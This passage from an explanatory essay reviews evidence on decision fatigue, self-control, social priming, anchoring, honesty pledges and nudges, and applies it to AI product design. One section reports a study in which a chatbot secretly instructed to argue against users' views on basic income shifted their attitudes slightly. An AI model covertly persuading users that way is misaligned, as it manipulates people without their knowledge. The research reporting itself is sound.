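The original data were never public, so nobody could settle the dispute by reanalysing them. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected 804 rulings from the same setting, made in 2005, 2006 and 2008. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study. The approval rate fell from about 60% to about 30% as cases got further from the last break. Converted by Glöckner's method, that drop is roughly d = 0.7, about a third of the original effect. After the team controlled for the judge, the prisoner's record and other factors, each additional case since the break lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

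The team also tested both objections. Prisoners with lawyers did tend to appear earlier, but approvals declined among represented and unrepresented prisoners alike. Hearings late in a session were about as long as early ones, which is not what Glöckner's account predicts. When the team dropped the first three or the last three cases of each session, the decline shrank but did not disappear. So something beyond lawyers and scheduling probably affected these rulings, though statistical controls cannot account for unrecorded differences between prisoners.

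Fatigue is less clearly the cause, since hunger or mood could produce the same pattern, and judges elsewhere do not always show that pattern. Meier and colleagues cite a study by Plonsky and colleagues of asylum judges who heard at most five cases a day, which found that earlier applicants were less likely to succeed than later ones.

Decisions can also change without getting worse. If the early rulings were too lenient, the late ones could be better. But prisoners who appeared one place later in a session were about one percentage point more likely to return to prison by 2013, apparently because fewer of them got parole. If that is the reason, some of the late rejections were mistakes even from the public's point of view. This inference fails if prisoners who appeared later were already more likely to reoffend.

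*Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) reports that writers on AI in law often cite the hungry judges to justify automated decision aids. Newer data make the effect more believable than it was in 2022, but they don't show whether an AI system would decide better. For these judges, a compulsory break would be cheaper to try.

### Prescriptions, operations and clean hands

Linder and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine, with primary care doctors becoming more likely to prescribe antibiotics as a shift went on. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes that result and gives the usual explanation, that tired doctors find prescribing attractive because it satisfies the patient and ends the visit quickly. But the paper's own data on upper respiratory infections showed no consistent trend from hour to hour.

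Persson and colleagues estimated that doctors at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled an operation for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and about 20% of the last. If tired doctors prescribe more and operate less, decision fatigue can explain a rise in treatment as well as a fall. Prescribing and not operating might each be the easier option in its setting, but if researchers decide which option is easier after seeing the data, almost any result will fit the theory.

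Besides the antibiotic result, Inzlicht cites a finding that medical workers are less likely to clean their hands at the end of a 12-hour shift than at the beginning. Hand-washing is a better test in one respect, because everyone agrees in advance that less of it is worse. But it is a routine that people skip or forget, and it involves little weighing of alternatives, so the finding is better evidence about long shifts than about the effect of making decisions.

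### What else changes during a shift

A doctor seeing the last patient of the morning has already made many decisions, but may also be running late. A rested doctor who was running late might write the same prescription as a tired one, to save time. A manager who blamed fatigue would add a break, which would put the doctor further behind.

*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts that found a similar problem among financial analysts. They were less accurate on days when they issued many forecasts. Forecasts can later be checked against actual earnings, but an analyst who issues many in one day also has less time for each, so fatigue may not explain the drop in accuracy.

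Cases may change with the time of day, since people who call a medical line at midnight differ from people who call at ten in the morning. Performance can also vary with the time of day or with sleep. Meier and colleagues cite research showing that students do worse on tests later in the day, and a study that used the change to daylight saving time to show that sleepy judges rule more harshly. A reviewer in the eleventh hour of a night shift is short of sleep as well as tired from work, and reducing the number of cases would help only with the tiredness from work.

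### Nurses who took the same calls

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided most of these confounds. Their registered report covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses at a Swedish medical advice line. Nurses rate how urgently a caller needs to see someone, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). The team predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, to be safe, and would more often give their usual rating for that type of complaint.

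The morning and afternoon shifts overlap for part of the afternoon, and calls go to nurses in an essentially random order, so both groups answered the same kinds of callers at the same time of day. In the 9,648 calls the team selected from this period, morning-shift nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had worked for a little over half an hour and taken about four. Most nurses worked both shifts on different days. The team also compared calls just before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, using only busy stretches with at least five calls on each side of the break.

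| Comparison | Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late in shift vs early in shift | Urgency rating | d = 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.10 |
| Late in shift vs early in shift | Odds of giving the usual rating | 1.07 times | 0.94 to 1.20 |
| Before break vs after break | Urgency rating | d = −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Before break vs after break | Odds of giving the usual rating | 0.91 times | 0.77 to 1.06 |

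The largest effect on urgency, d = 0.05, is 0.07 of a step on the five-step scale. Before the break, when nurses should have been more tired, both estimates were in the opposite direction to the prediction.

Andersson and colleagues overstate the evidence when they report that the data were at least 22 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was decision fatigue. Their statistical model treated a change of ten points as plausible on a scale that only runs from 0 to 4, and any small effect looks unlikely under that assumption. If we assume instead that decision fatigue would usually be smaller than d = 0.2, the odds for the late-shift urgency ratings are close to even. The intervals are more informative. All four exclude an effect much larger than about 0.1 in the predicted direction, which is half of what the team designed the study to detect.

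In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 in the morning, 19.3% at around 6 in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. The team thinks that changes in the mix of callers and the opening hours of local clinics are more likely explanations than decision fatigue. A study that used time of day as its measure of fatigue, as many have, could have reported the rise as a decline in judgement.

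The study has limits that matter for anyone who supervises reviewers. It measured changes in ratings but did not check whether they were right. If tired nurses rated some callers too high and others too low, the average could stay the same. The nurses also used software that guided them through a caller's symptoms, which may have protected them from lapses. The team had to infer breaks from gaps between calls and never asked the nurses how tired they were.

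### Staffing a review queue

For skilled work in shifts of six to eight hours with proper breaks, a manager can assume that average judgements will change very little over a shift. This is consistent with the decline Dang's team found after half an hour of a hard laboratory task, because the nurses averaged almost five minutes between calls, though they spent some of that time on paperwork, and real patients depended on them.

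The evidence is less reassuring for 12-hour shifts, where hand-washing seems to decline, and the question is still largely open for night work. There are good reasons to limit both apart from decision fatigue, such as sleep and staff welfare.

There is much weaker evidence that decisions get worse with the number already made. Danziger and colleagues found that the number of cases since the break predicted rulings better than the number of minutes did, and took this as a hint that deciding itself was tiring. But the two measures had a correlation of 0.72, and Glöckner's scheduling artefact would also follow the number of cases more closely than the minutes elapsed. In the newer parole data, minutes since the break also predicted rulings. Augenblick and Nicholson found that voters increasingly chose the status quo as they worked through a ballot. This fits the idea, but unlike voters, paid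 reviewers usually face consequences for a careless choice. The Swedish nurses rated callers almost identically to their fresh colleagues, despite having taken more than 20 extra calls.

So this research provides no basis for a rule that a reviewer becomes unreliable after, say, 50 approvals. It also doesn't show that 300 quick approvals a day are safe, because the nurses took about 21 calls in a typical shift and talked to every caller. A reviewer who clicks through hundreds of nearly identical requests is more like a baggage screener, whose main difficulty is noticing a rare problem.

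A company with a large queue of cases could repeat the Swedish comparison on its own staff by staggering shifts, assigning cases at random and comparing tired and fresh reviewers during the same hours. Detecting a standardized effect of 0.1 would take about 1,600 decisions from each group, and more in practice because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Mixing in cases with known right answers would also let the company measure mistakes, which the Swedish team could not.

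## What do people with good self-control do differently?

Some people save money, finish their work early and go to bed on time for decades, while others struggle with all of it. Psychologists call this lasting difference "trait self-control." The evidence for it has held up much better than the evidence for the separate claim that willpower fades during an afternoon.

### The Dunedin children

The best-known evidence comes from Dunedin, New Zealand, where researchers have followed 1,037 children born in 1972 and 1973. Parents, teachers, observers and the children themselves rated behaviour such as restlessness, impatience and difficulty sticking with a task. *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (Moffitt, Caspi and colleagues, 2011) reported that children with lower ratings had worse health, more money problems, more dependence on drugs and more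 criminal convictions at 32. These differences remained after the team accounted for IQ and the family's social class. The pattern held across the whole range, so even children with above-average self-control tended to do worse than those at the top.

In *Attention and behavior problems in childhood predict adult financial status*, Koepp, Watts and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis with 1,168 American children born around 1991 and 16,506 British children born in 1958. They did not preregister their analysis, but they followed the original closely and got very similar results. In the American group, children whose ratings were one standard deviation worse had 1.74 times the odds of having been in jail by age 26.

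Koepp and colleagues wrote about "attention and behavior problems" instead of self-control because they found that most of the questions in their measure described hyperactive, inattentive or aggressive behaviour. A child may hit others for reasons that have little to do with resisting temptation.

### The marshmallow test

The marshmallow test measures something narrower, the ability to wait for a larger reward. Between 1967 and 1973, the psychologist Walter Mischel tested about 550 children at Stanford University's nursery school. In the best-known version, a child could ring a bell and eat one treat immediately, or get two by waiting up to 15 or 20 minutes for the experimenter to return. In 1990 Shoda, Mischel and Peake reported that children who had waited longer went on to score higher on the SAT, an American university admissions test. The correlations were 0.57 for mathematics and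 0.42 for the verbal section.

Collins (2018) points out in *The marshmallow test held up OK* that those figures came from only 35 children. The confidence interval for the verbal score ran from 0.10 to 0.66, and the original researchers warned that their estimates could be too high. Schools and parents focused more on the result than on the warning, and Cookie Monster learned to delay gratification on *Sesame Street*.

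*Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) used a larger and more varied American sample and concentrated on children whose mothers had not completed college. These children had to wait only 7 minutes. The correlation between how long they waited and their school achievement at 15 was 0.28, about half the original size. Most of the difference in achievement was between children who could not wait 20 seconds and everyone else. Mischel had hoped to teach children ways to distract themselves from the treat, but Collins doubts that such strategies matter much in the first 20 seconds.

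The link had almost disappeared by adulthood. Among 702 members of the same American cohort, those who had waited longer as children had slightly more education and a slightly lower body mass index at age 26 (correlations of 0.17 and −0.17). Neither correlation was statistically significant after adjustment for family background and early home environment. Waiting time did not predict earnings, depression or trouble with the police even before adjustment.

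Mischel also helped plan a preregistered follow-up of the original Stanford children in their 40s. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *New Study Disavows Marshmallow Test’s Predictive Powers*, waiting time predicted none of about a dozen outcomes, including net worth and smoking. With 113 people, the study would often have missed a correlation below about 0.26, so it could not rule out a weak link. But an index of self-control, based on 86 answers that parents and participants had given over 20 years, predicted midlife outcomes moderately well. Years of ratings from several people reveal more about a child than one short marshmallow test, which may also explain why the Dunedin result held up better.

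### Does self-control cause the better outcomes?

Suppose wealthier parents can more easily keep their promises and pay for tutoring. Their children would have good reason to expect the second marshmallow, and would later do well at school even if the ability to wait made no difference. If waiting made no difference, teaching a poorer child to wait would do nothing for that child's grades.

Researchers therefore check how much of a link remains when they compare children from similar backgrounds. For Koepp's cohorts, the first column of figures below is adjusted for IQ and social class, and the second is also adjusted for home environment and school achievement.

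| Childhood measure | Later outcome | Before these controls | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra minute of waiting | Achievement at 15 | 0.10 standard deviations | about 0.03 |
| Waiting time, per standard deviation | Education at 26 | 0.17 standard deviations | −0.01 |
| Behaviour problems, per standard deviation (US) | Education at 26 | −0.22 standard deviations | −0.13 |
| Behaviour problems, per standard deviation (UK) | Education at 33 | −0.13 standard deviations | −0.08 |
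| Behaviour problems, per standard deviation (US) | Ever in jail by 26 | 1.74 times the odds | 1.63 times |

Statistical controls can also hide part of a real effect. If patient children learn more before they are 4, patience helps them partly by improving their early cognitive ability, and controlling for that ability removes this part of the effect. *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions* reports a preregistered reanalysis of the data Watts and colleagues used. Using the approach of the original marshmallow studies, it found that waiting time significantly predicted three of five outcomes. This supports the claim that the test predicts something, but it doesn't show that waiting causes the outcomes.

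Moffitt and colleagues compared 500 pairs of non-identical British twins and found that the twin with less self-control at age 5 was more likely to smoke and do badly at school by age 12. Parents and household income can't easily explain a difference between twins who grew up together, but genes can, since non-identical twins share only about half of the genes that vary between people.

Kevenaar, van Bergen and colleagues (2023) therefore used both identical and non-identical twins in *The relationship of school performance with self-control and grit is strongly genetic*. Dutch teachers rated 12-year-olds on school performance, self-control and grit, which here meant perseverance. Self-control and grit together explained 28.4% of the variation in school performance, but only 4.4% once the model allowed the same genes to influence all three. This is equivalent to a drop in correlation from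 about 0.53 to 0.21. The result depends on the assumptions of the twin model and covers only school performance, but it suggests that self-control has a real effect, though a much smaller one than the raw correlation implies.

Koepp and colleagues describe even their adjusted figures as upper limits on what an intervention could achieve, so anyone who sells an app to build self-control should not promise the differences seen in the Dunedin study.

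### Avoiding temptation

In 2012 Wilhelm Hofmann and three colleagues, including Baumeister and Vohs, reported on 205 adults who carried beepers for a week and recorded about 7,800 desires. Those who scored high on a self-control questionnaire felt less conflict between their desires and their goals, and resisted desires less often than other people did.

Milyavskaya and Inzlicht similarly found in 2017, among 159 students, that those who experienced fewer temptations during one week made more progress on their goals by the end of the term. How hard students tried to resist temptation did not predict their progress. In six studies with 2,274 people, Galla and Duckworth found that habits accounted for part of the link between self-control and good outcomes. For example, a student who always does homework at the same desk after dinner has less to decide each evening.

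These studies are mostly correlational and rely heavily on self-report. Strong habits may result from earlier resistance, and some people may find sweets or social media less tempting. The findings fit together well enough to make avoiding temptation a promising strategy, but only experiments can show whether it helps people who don't already use it.

### Training, planning and commitment

Self-control training instead tries to make people better at resisting temptation. Participants might use their weaker hand for everyday tasks for two weeks, on the theory that self-control grows with exercise like a muscle. Friese and colleagues pooled 33 such studies in 2017 and found an average effect of about 0.30 standard deviations. Correcting for publication bias reduced it to between 0.13 and 0.24, and studies with an author who supported the muscle theory tended to find larger effects. At 0.13,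 a trained person would do better than an untrained one only 54% of the time.

If-then plans require much less work. A person picks a cue and a response in advance, such as "If I get into bed, then I will put my phone in the drawer." The 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer covers 642 tests and found average effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. Simple versions can have no effect, though. In an experiment with 877 people, Carrera and colleagues asked gym members to choose the days and times of their visits for the next two weeks, and attendance did not improve. If-then plans are easy enough to try, but a product team should expect a smaller effect than the published average.

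A commitment device goes further by letting people restrict their own future choices. In an experiment in the Philippines, Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted. Smokers who were offered the account, including those who turned it down, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not. Commitment devices can work well for the people who use them, but usually few people do.

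### Limits that people set on their own phones

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested a commitment device that was far more popular. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then let a randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Once people reached a limit, that app stopped working, and in most cases they could not override the block immediately.

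Participants did not have to set limits and earned nothing for doing so. Still, 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept using them until the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the whole group spent 22 minutes a day less on the six types of app than the control group, a 16% reduction. The effect faded only slightly, so novelty probably does not explain it.

The researchers infer that people had self-control problems, which they define as using more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance. Someone who can stop after half an hour gains nothing from a lock, yet participants gave up $4.20 on average to keep it for three weeks. Use of the limits continued for 12 weeks, and people who used them also tended to show on other measures that they wanted to cut down. Both findings are hard to explain if participants set limits just to please the researchers.

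A separate part of the experiment tested whether social media use is habit-forming. For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes less per day, about a third of the original reduction. In the three weeks after that, they used them 12 minutes less per day, about a fifth of it.

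Because of this carry-over, the long-run effect of self-control problems should be larger than 22 minutes. The researchers put both results into an economic model and estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes less per day, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. This estimate is less certain than the measured 22 minutes because it depends on assumptions about how demand responds to habit and how quickly habits fade.

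Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, add that the surveys walked people through setting limits to match the screen time they considered ideal. Just adding the feature to a settings menu would probably have had a smaller effect. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became as common. Weighting the sample to resemble the American population made the estimated self-control problem larger.

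The payments significantly improved overall well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people felt less distracted. Access to limits did not significantly improve overall well-being, and neither treatment significantly affected happiness, depression or anxiety. Limits are therefore worth offering because they help people spend their time as they intended, but a company should not advertise them as a treatment for unhappiness.

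### User-set limits in AI products

If some people use a company's chatbot more than they want to, the company could copy this experiment's distinctive features. It could ask new users how much time they want to spend, help them set a matching limit, and delay any increase until the next day. Such a limit lets people decide beforehand, while a pop-up break reminder leaves them to resist at the moment of temptation. The limits built into Android and iPhones at the time were easier to override than the experiment's.

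Users should choose their own daily limits. In the phone experiment, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day to phone use for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. A 30-minute default for everyone, which a US senator proposed for social media in 2019, would inconvenience many people who have no self-control problem.

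People also mix work and leisure more on chatbots than on Instagram. A daily limit could cut someone off halfway through a tax return because they had chatted idly for an hour that morning. It may be better to let people limit their time with a particular companion character, or block casual chats after midnight, while leaving other uses open.

The 22-minute reduction is a reason to test such limits on chatbots, though the effect there could be larger or smaller. A company could offer limits to a random group of users and compare everyone in that group with everyone who did not get the offer. Comparing only the people who set limits with those who declined would be misleading, because people who set limits may already be trying to cut down. The company should also count time on rival chatbots, since a user who hits a limit on one can open another.

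## Can cues that people barely notice steer what they do?

Social priming is the claim that incidental exposure to an idea changes a person's later social judgement or behaviour without the person noticing. People who set a time limit on their phone, by contrast, know they are trying to change their own behaviour. If the claim is true, a company could make reviewers more careful by putting words such as "thorough" near the approve button, and a chatbot could steer its users with words they barely register. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

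### Old age and walking speed

In 1996 Bargh, Chen and Burrows gave 30 students at New York University what they described as a language test. Each item contained five jumbled words, and students had to make a sentence from four of them. One group's items included words associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo", "grey" and "wrinkle", but none that referred to slowness. The other group saw neutral words. As the students left, someone sitting in the corridor secretly timed them walking 9.75 metres. The old-age group averaged 8.28 seconds and the neutral group 7.30. With another 30 students, the times were 8.20 and 7.23 seconds.

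Bargh and colleagues argued that the words activated a stereotype of elderly people, that the stereotype includes slowness, and that an active idea of a behaviour makes people more likely to carry it out. They questioned 19 other students right after the word task, and only one had noticed any connection with old age. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who studies replicability, puts the two effects at d = 1.04 and 0.79 in Replication Index's *Elderly Priming*. Both are larger than the published average effect for ego depletion before correction for bias.

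In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels, using hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The old-age group took 6.27 seconds and the neutral group 6.39, a difference that chance could easily produce.

They then tested whether an experimenter's expectations could produce the effect. They told five of 10 experimenters that the old-age words would make people walk more slowly, and the other five that the words would make people walk faster. Each experimenter's first participant was an accomplice who walked as that experimenter had been told to expect. The experimenters then tested 50 real participants, knowing which words each one had seen. They timed each walk with a stopwatch, and the sensors timed it as well.

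| What the experimenter expected | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

People who had seen words about old age actually walked more slowly when the experimenters expected them to, perhaps because they picked up cues from the experimenters' behaviour. When the experimenters expected faster walking, they recorded a difference in speed, although the sensors showed no real one.

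This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from just 10 experimenters, and it may not explain the 1996 result. The 1996 article says the experimenter who gave the word task packed the tests beforehand and picked them at random so that he would not know each student's group, although Doyen and colleagues wrote that the article did not report whether he knew. A glance at the page would have revealed the group, so he could have conveyed his expectations to the students, but nobody has shown that he did. The result could also be due to chance, since each group had about 15 people.

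Bargh replied that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness, and that too many old-age words could have made people aware of the theme. Doyen's team had chosen its words partly by surveying 80 people about old age. According to Replication Index, the team later ran another replication to address Bargh's objections, which also failed. Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, urged the leading priming researchers to settle the matter with rigorous replications of their own, but they never did so together.

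### Who runs the replication

Because one failed replication could be a fluke, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected every close replication they could find, that is, every study that tried to copy the original method as exactly as possible. They found 70 replications of 49 findings, with about 30,000 participants. Of these replications, 94% found a smaller effect than the original, and only 17% found a significant effect in the original direction. The average effect was d = 0.72 in the original studies and d = 0.14 in the replications.

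Success depended heavily on who ran the replication:

| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included an author of the original study | 18 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.58 |
| Included no original author | 52 | 0 | 0.002 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

If social priming had no effect, about one replication in 40 would still show a significant effect in the original direction by chance, so we would expect one or two among the 52. Seeing none is consistent with no effect.

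Mac Giolla and colleagues dispute the defenses that priming effects are delicate and depend on context, or that replicators lack the original researchers' skill. They point out that more than 160 people worked on the 52 independent replications, and that some unknown condition would have had to cancel the effect in every one. The results of these replications also varied no more than chance would produce. If the effect depended on context, it should have appeared in some places and not in others. Bias is a simpler explanation for the original researchers' success, though the review's evidence is not proof of it. Only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 43.

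The independent teams tested only 35 findings and may have picked ones they already doubted. The review also left out studies that did not explicitly set out to replicate an earlier one. Schimmack mentions a 2011 study by Wyer that found an effect of 0.70 on walking speed, but the review evidently did not count it. So a few priming effects may be real, but no close replication by an independent team has yet confirmed one.

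### A moderate average that predicts little

*Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reached a much more favourable conclusion, that priming is real. It combined 862 effects from 351 studies in which researchers showed people words or images connected with ideas such as achievement, money or God, then measured their behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.37, and it remained positive after several corrections for publication bias.

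Schimmack disputes this in Replication Index's *Priming*. He notes that only three of the 224 reports were preregistered, and that the average effect in preregistered studies was d = 0.02. Three reports are too few to be decisive, but they agree with the independent replications. He also notes that 84% of the effects came from cues that people could plainly see, and only 38% came from studies that questioned people closely about what they had noticed. Most of the effects therefore provide little evidence about influence outside awareness.

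He mainly objects that Dai and colleagues report no prediction interval for new studies. He says a reanalysis gives a very wide interval that includes negative effects, but he does not report the figures. For the elderly-words experiment alone, he combined the 15 tests available by 2012 and found an average effect of 0.42 after correcting for bias. The prediction interval ran from −0.10 to 1.03, so anything from a slight reversal to a very large effect would not have been surprising in a new study.

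Money priming has the same problem. An earlier meta-analysis by Lodder and colleagues, listed by Dai and colleagues, found an average of d = 0.31 across 246 effects, with a standard deviation of about 0.34 between true effects. These figures give a prediction interval from about −0.37 to 0.99, and they imply that a reminder of money would push people in the opposite direction in nearly one new setting in five. The preregistered studies in that meta-analysis showed no significant effect.

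A designer should therefore assume that a few well-chosen words near an approve button will not make reviewers more careful. Anyone who disagrees can easily test this on real users, but should preregister the test.

### Related words and visible numbers

Earlier information can affect thought, despite the failure of social priming. In semantic priming, people recognise a word faster after seeing a related one. *On the psychology of environmental preferences* describes the standard task, in which people decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters is a word. They recognise "nurse" sooner after "doctor" than after "airplane". A meta-analysis by Van den Bussche and colleagues, also listed by Dai's team, found an average effect of 0.80 even when the earlier word appeared too briefly for people to see it consciously. But the experiments on walking speed could work only if the words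 also changed how people acted, which is a much bigger step than recognising a word a moment sooner.

Anchoring matters more for AI design. It is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10, and 45 among people who saw 65. The anchors differed by 55 points and the median estimates by 20, so the estimates shifted by about 36% of the difference between the anchors (20 ÷ 55).

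Klein and colleagues tested both anchoring and social priming in the first Many Labs project (2014), with 6,344 people in 36 samples. In one anchoring test, they told some people that the distance from San Francisco to New York was more than 1,500 miles and others that it was less than 6,000 miles, then asked everyone to estimate the distance. All four anchoring effects replicated, each with d above 1. Subtle exposure to the American flag or a faint picture of money had no detectable effect on people's political and social attitudes.

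People need to pay attention to a number for it to affect their judgments, though. Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo tested incidental numbers of this kind in 2020 and found little evidence that the numbers had an effect.

People are supposed to consider an AI system's estimate, so it is likely to act as an anchor. Suppose a bank employee would judge a borrower's risk of default to be 20%, but first sees an AI estimate of 5%. If that estimate had the same pull as Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, the employee would answer about 14.6%, and the real disagreement of 15 points would shrink to 9.6. A bank that investigates only cases where the two estimates differ by at least 10 points would miss this one. The pull could be stronger in practice, because people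 have good reason to take an AI estimate more seriously than a number from a wheel.

Moving towards the AI estimate is sensible if the system is usually right and the employee only needs the best available answer. It is a problem when the bank wants an independent check, because the employee's answer partly reflects the AI estimate. The bank can avoid this by recording the employee's estimate before showing them the AI one. Anchoring can distort a judgement even when the person rejects the advice, so how often people accept wrong AI advice is a separate question.

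### Signing before filling in a form

In 2012 five researchers reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration of accuracy at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. They argued that signing first makes people think about ethics before they have a chance to cheat. In two laboratory experiments with 161 people in total, participants who signed first were less likely to exaggerate how many puzzles they had solved. A field experiment with 13,488 car insurance customers then appeared to show the same effect. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles (10%) more than those who signed at the bottom, although higher mileage can mean a higher premium.

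Governments around the world put effort into having people sign forms at the beginning instead of the end, a change that costs almost nothing and was meant to reduce dishonesty. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six failed attempts to find the effect, with 5,794 people in total. All five original researchers were on the team. The closest replication had 1,235 participants, compared with 101 in the original, and found no difference larger than d = 0.07 on any of its three measures. The team also disclosed that in the original experiment with insurance customers, the two groups' odometer readings differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which should not happen with random assignment.

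In 2021 Data Colada, a blog by three researchers, published evidence that the insurance data were fraudulent. The journal retracted the paper over concerns about fabricated data, as Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* reports. Two years later, Data Colada's *Clusterfake* presented evidence of fraud in one of the laboratory experiments, which Kristal and colleagues had tried to replicate.

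Signing may still be better than not signing. In *Collective Honesty*, 2 of 20 people exaggerated their scores when they had to sign at the top, compared with 9 of 23 when there was nothing to sign, but that sample is tiny. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports larger, preregistered studies and concludes that a written promise to be honest might help, but only slightly.

Many AI products ask users for a similar promise by having them tick a box labelled "I have checked this output and take responsibility for it." Moving the box to the top of the page is unlikely to help. A pledge might discourage a few people from lying about whether they checked, but someone who read the output and missed an error can tick the box honestly. The box may help assign responsibility afterwards, but a company should not count it as evidence that anyone found the mistakes.

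### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Besides showing people a few words, a chatbot can slip an argument into a conversation about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test this. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified version. At the end, some of those users had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

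The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. These shifts are equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The interval for the covert figure ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the covert arguments may have had no effect on this measure.

Basic income came up less often than the researchers had expected. They had chosen the subject because it relates to jobs, money and AI, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never saw basic income mentioned.

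The rarity of the covert arguments does not fully explain why they had less effect than the open conversation. Among people who did receive them, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than others. The covert passages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably favoured the open conversation too, because the researchers measured attitudes immediately afterwards. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose chatbot had an opening to raise the subject in the last 24 hours, so the effect may fade with time, though this comparison was not randomised.

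Users in that group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, so the campaign was not entirely covert. They were slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot, too. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably persuade more users but also risk losing more.

Velez and colleagues tested one restrained instruction on one policy, so a company that trained a model to persuade, or slanted its sources, might have a larger effect. Even a shift of 1 point could decide a close election. Outsiders can look for such campaigns by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers start to lean one way, since covert arguments still have to appear in the text. For a product team, the larger risk is a chatbot that argues openly and at length with someone who has chosen to discuss the subject.

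## How much do nudges change behaviour?

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised nudges in their 2008 book *Nudge* as a way to steer people without bans or significant incentives. Examples include a tax office telling people that nine out of ten people pay on time, and a chatbot company turning on a privacy setting by default for new users. Most nudges are visible and act directly on the decision, so the failed replications of social priming are only weak evidence against them.

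### One dataset, several averages

In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. At that size, a randomly chosen person who was nudged would score higher than one who wasn't about 62% of the time. The team found signs of publication bias and calculated that the average could be as low as 0.08 if the bias was severe, but based its conclusions on the uncorrected figure.

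Two other teams corrected the same data for publication bias. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three methods and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, got 0.04, and also analysed each type of nudge separately:

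| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d | 95% interval for the corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Information, such as telling people what others do | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Structure, such as changing the default | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

The title of the second paper sounds more damning than its results. Across all nudges, the data were about equally likely with or without an average effect. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the average rose to 0.11, and the data were about three times as likely with an effect as without one. They found strong evidence against an average effect for information nudges and moderate evidence against one for assistance nudges. The evidence for structure nudges was inconclusive.

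### How a selection model gets from 0.43 to zero

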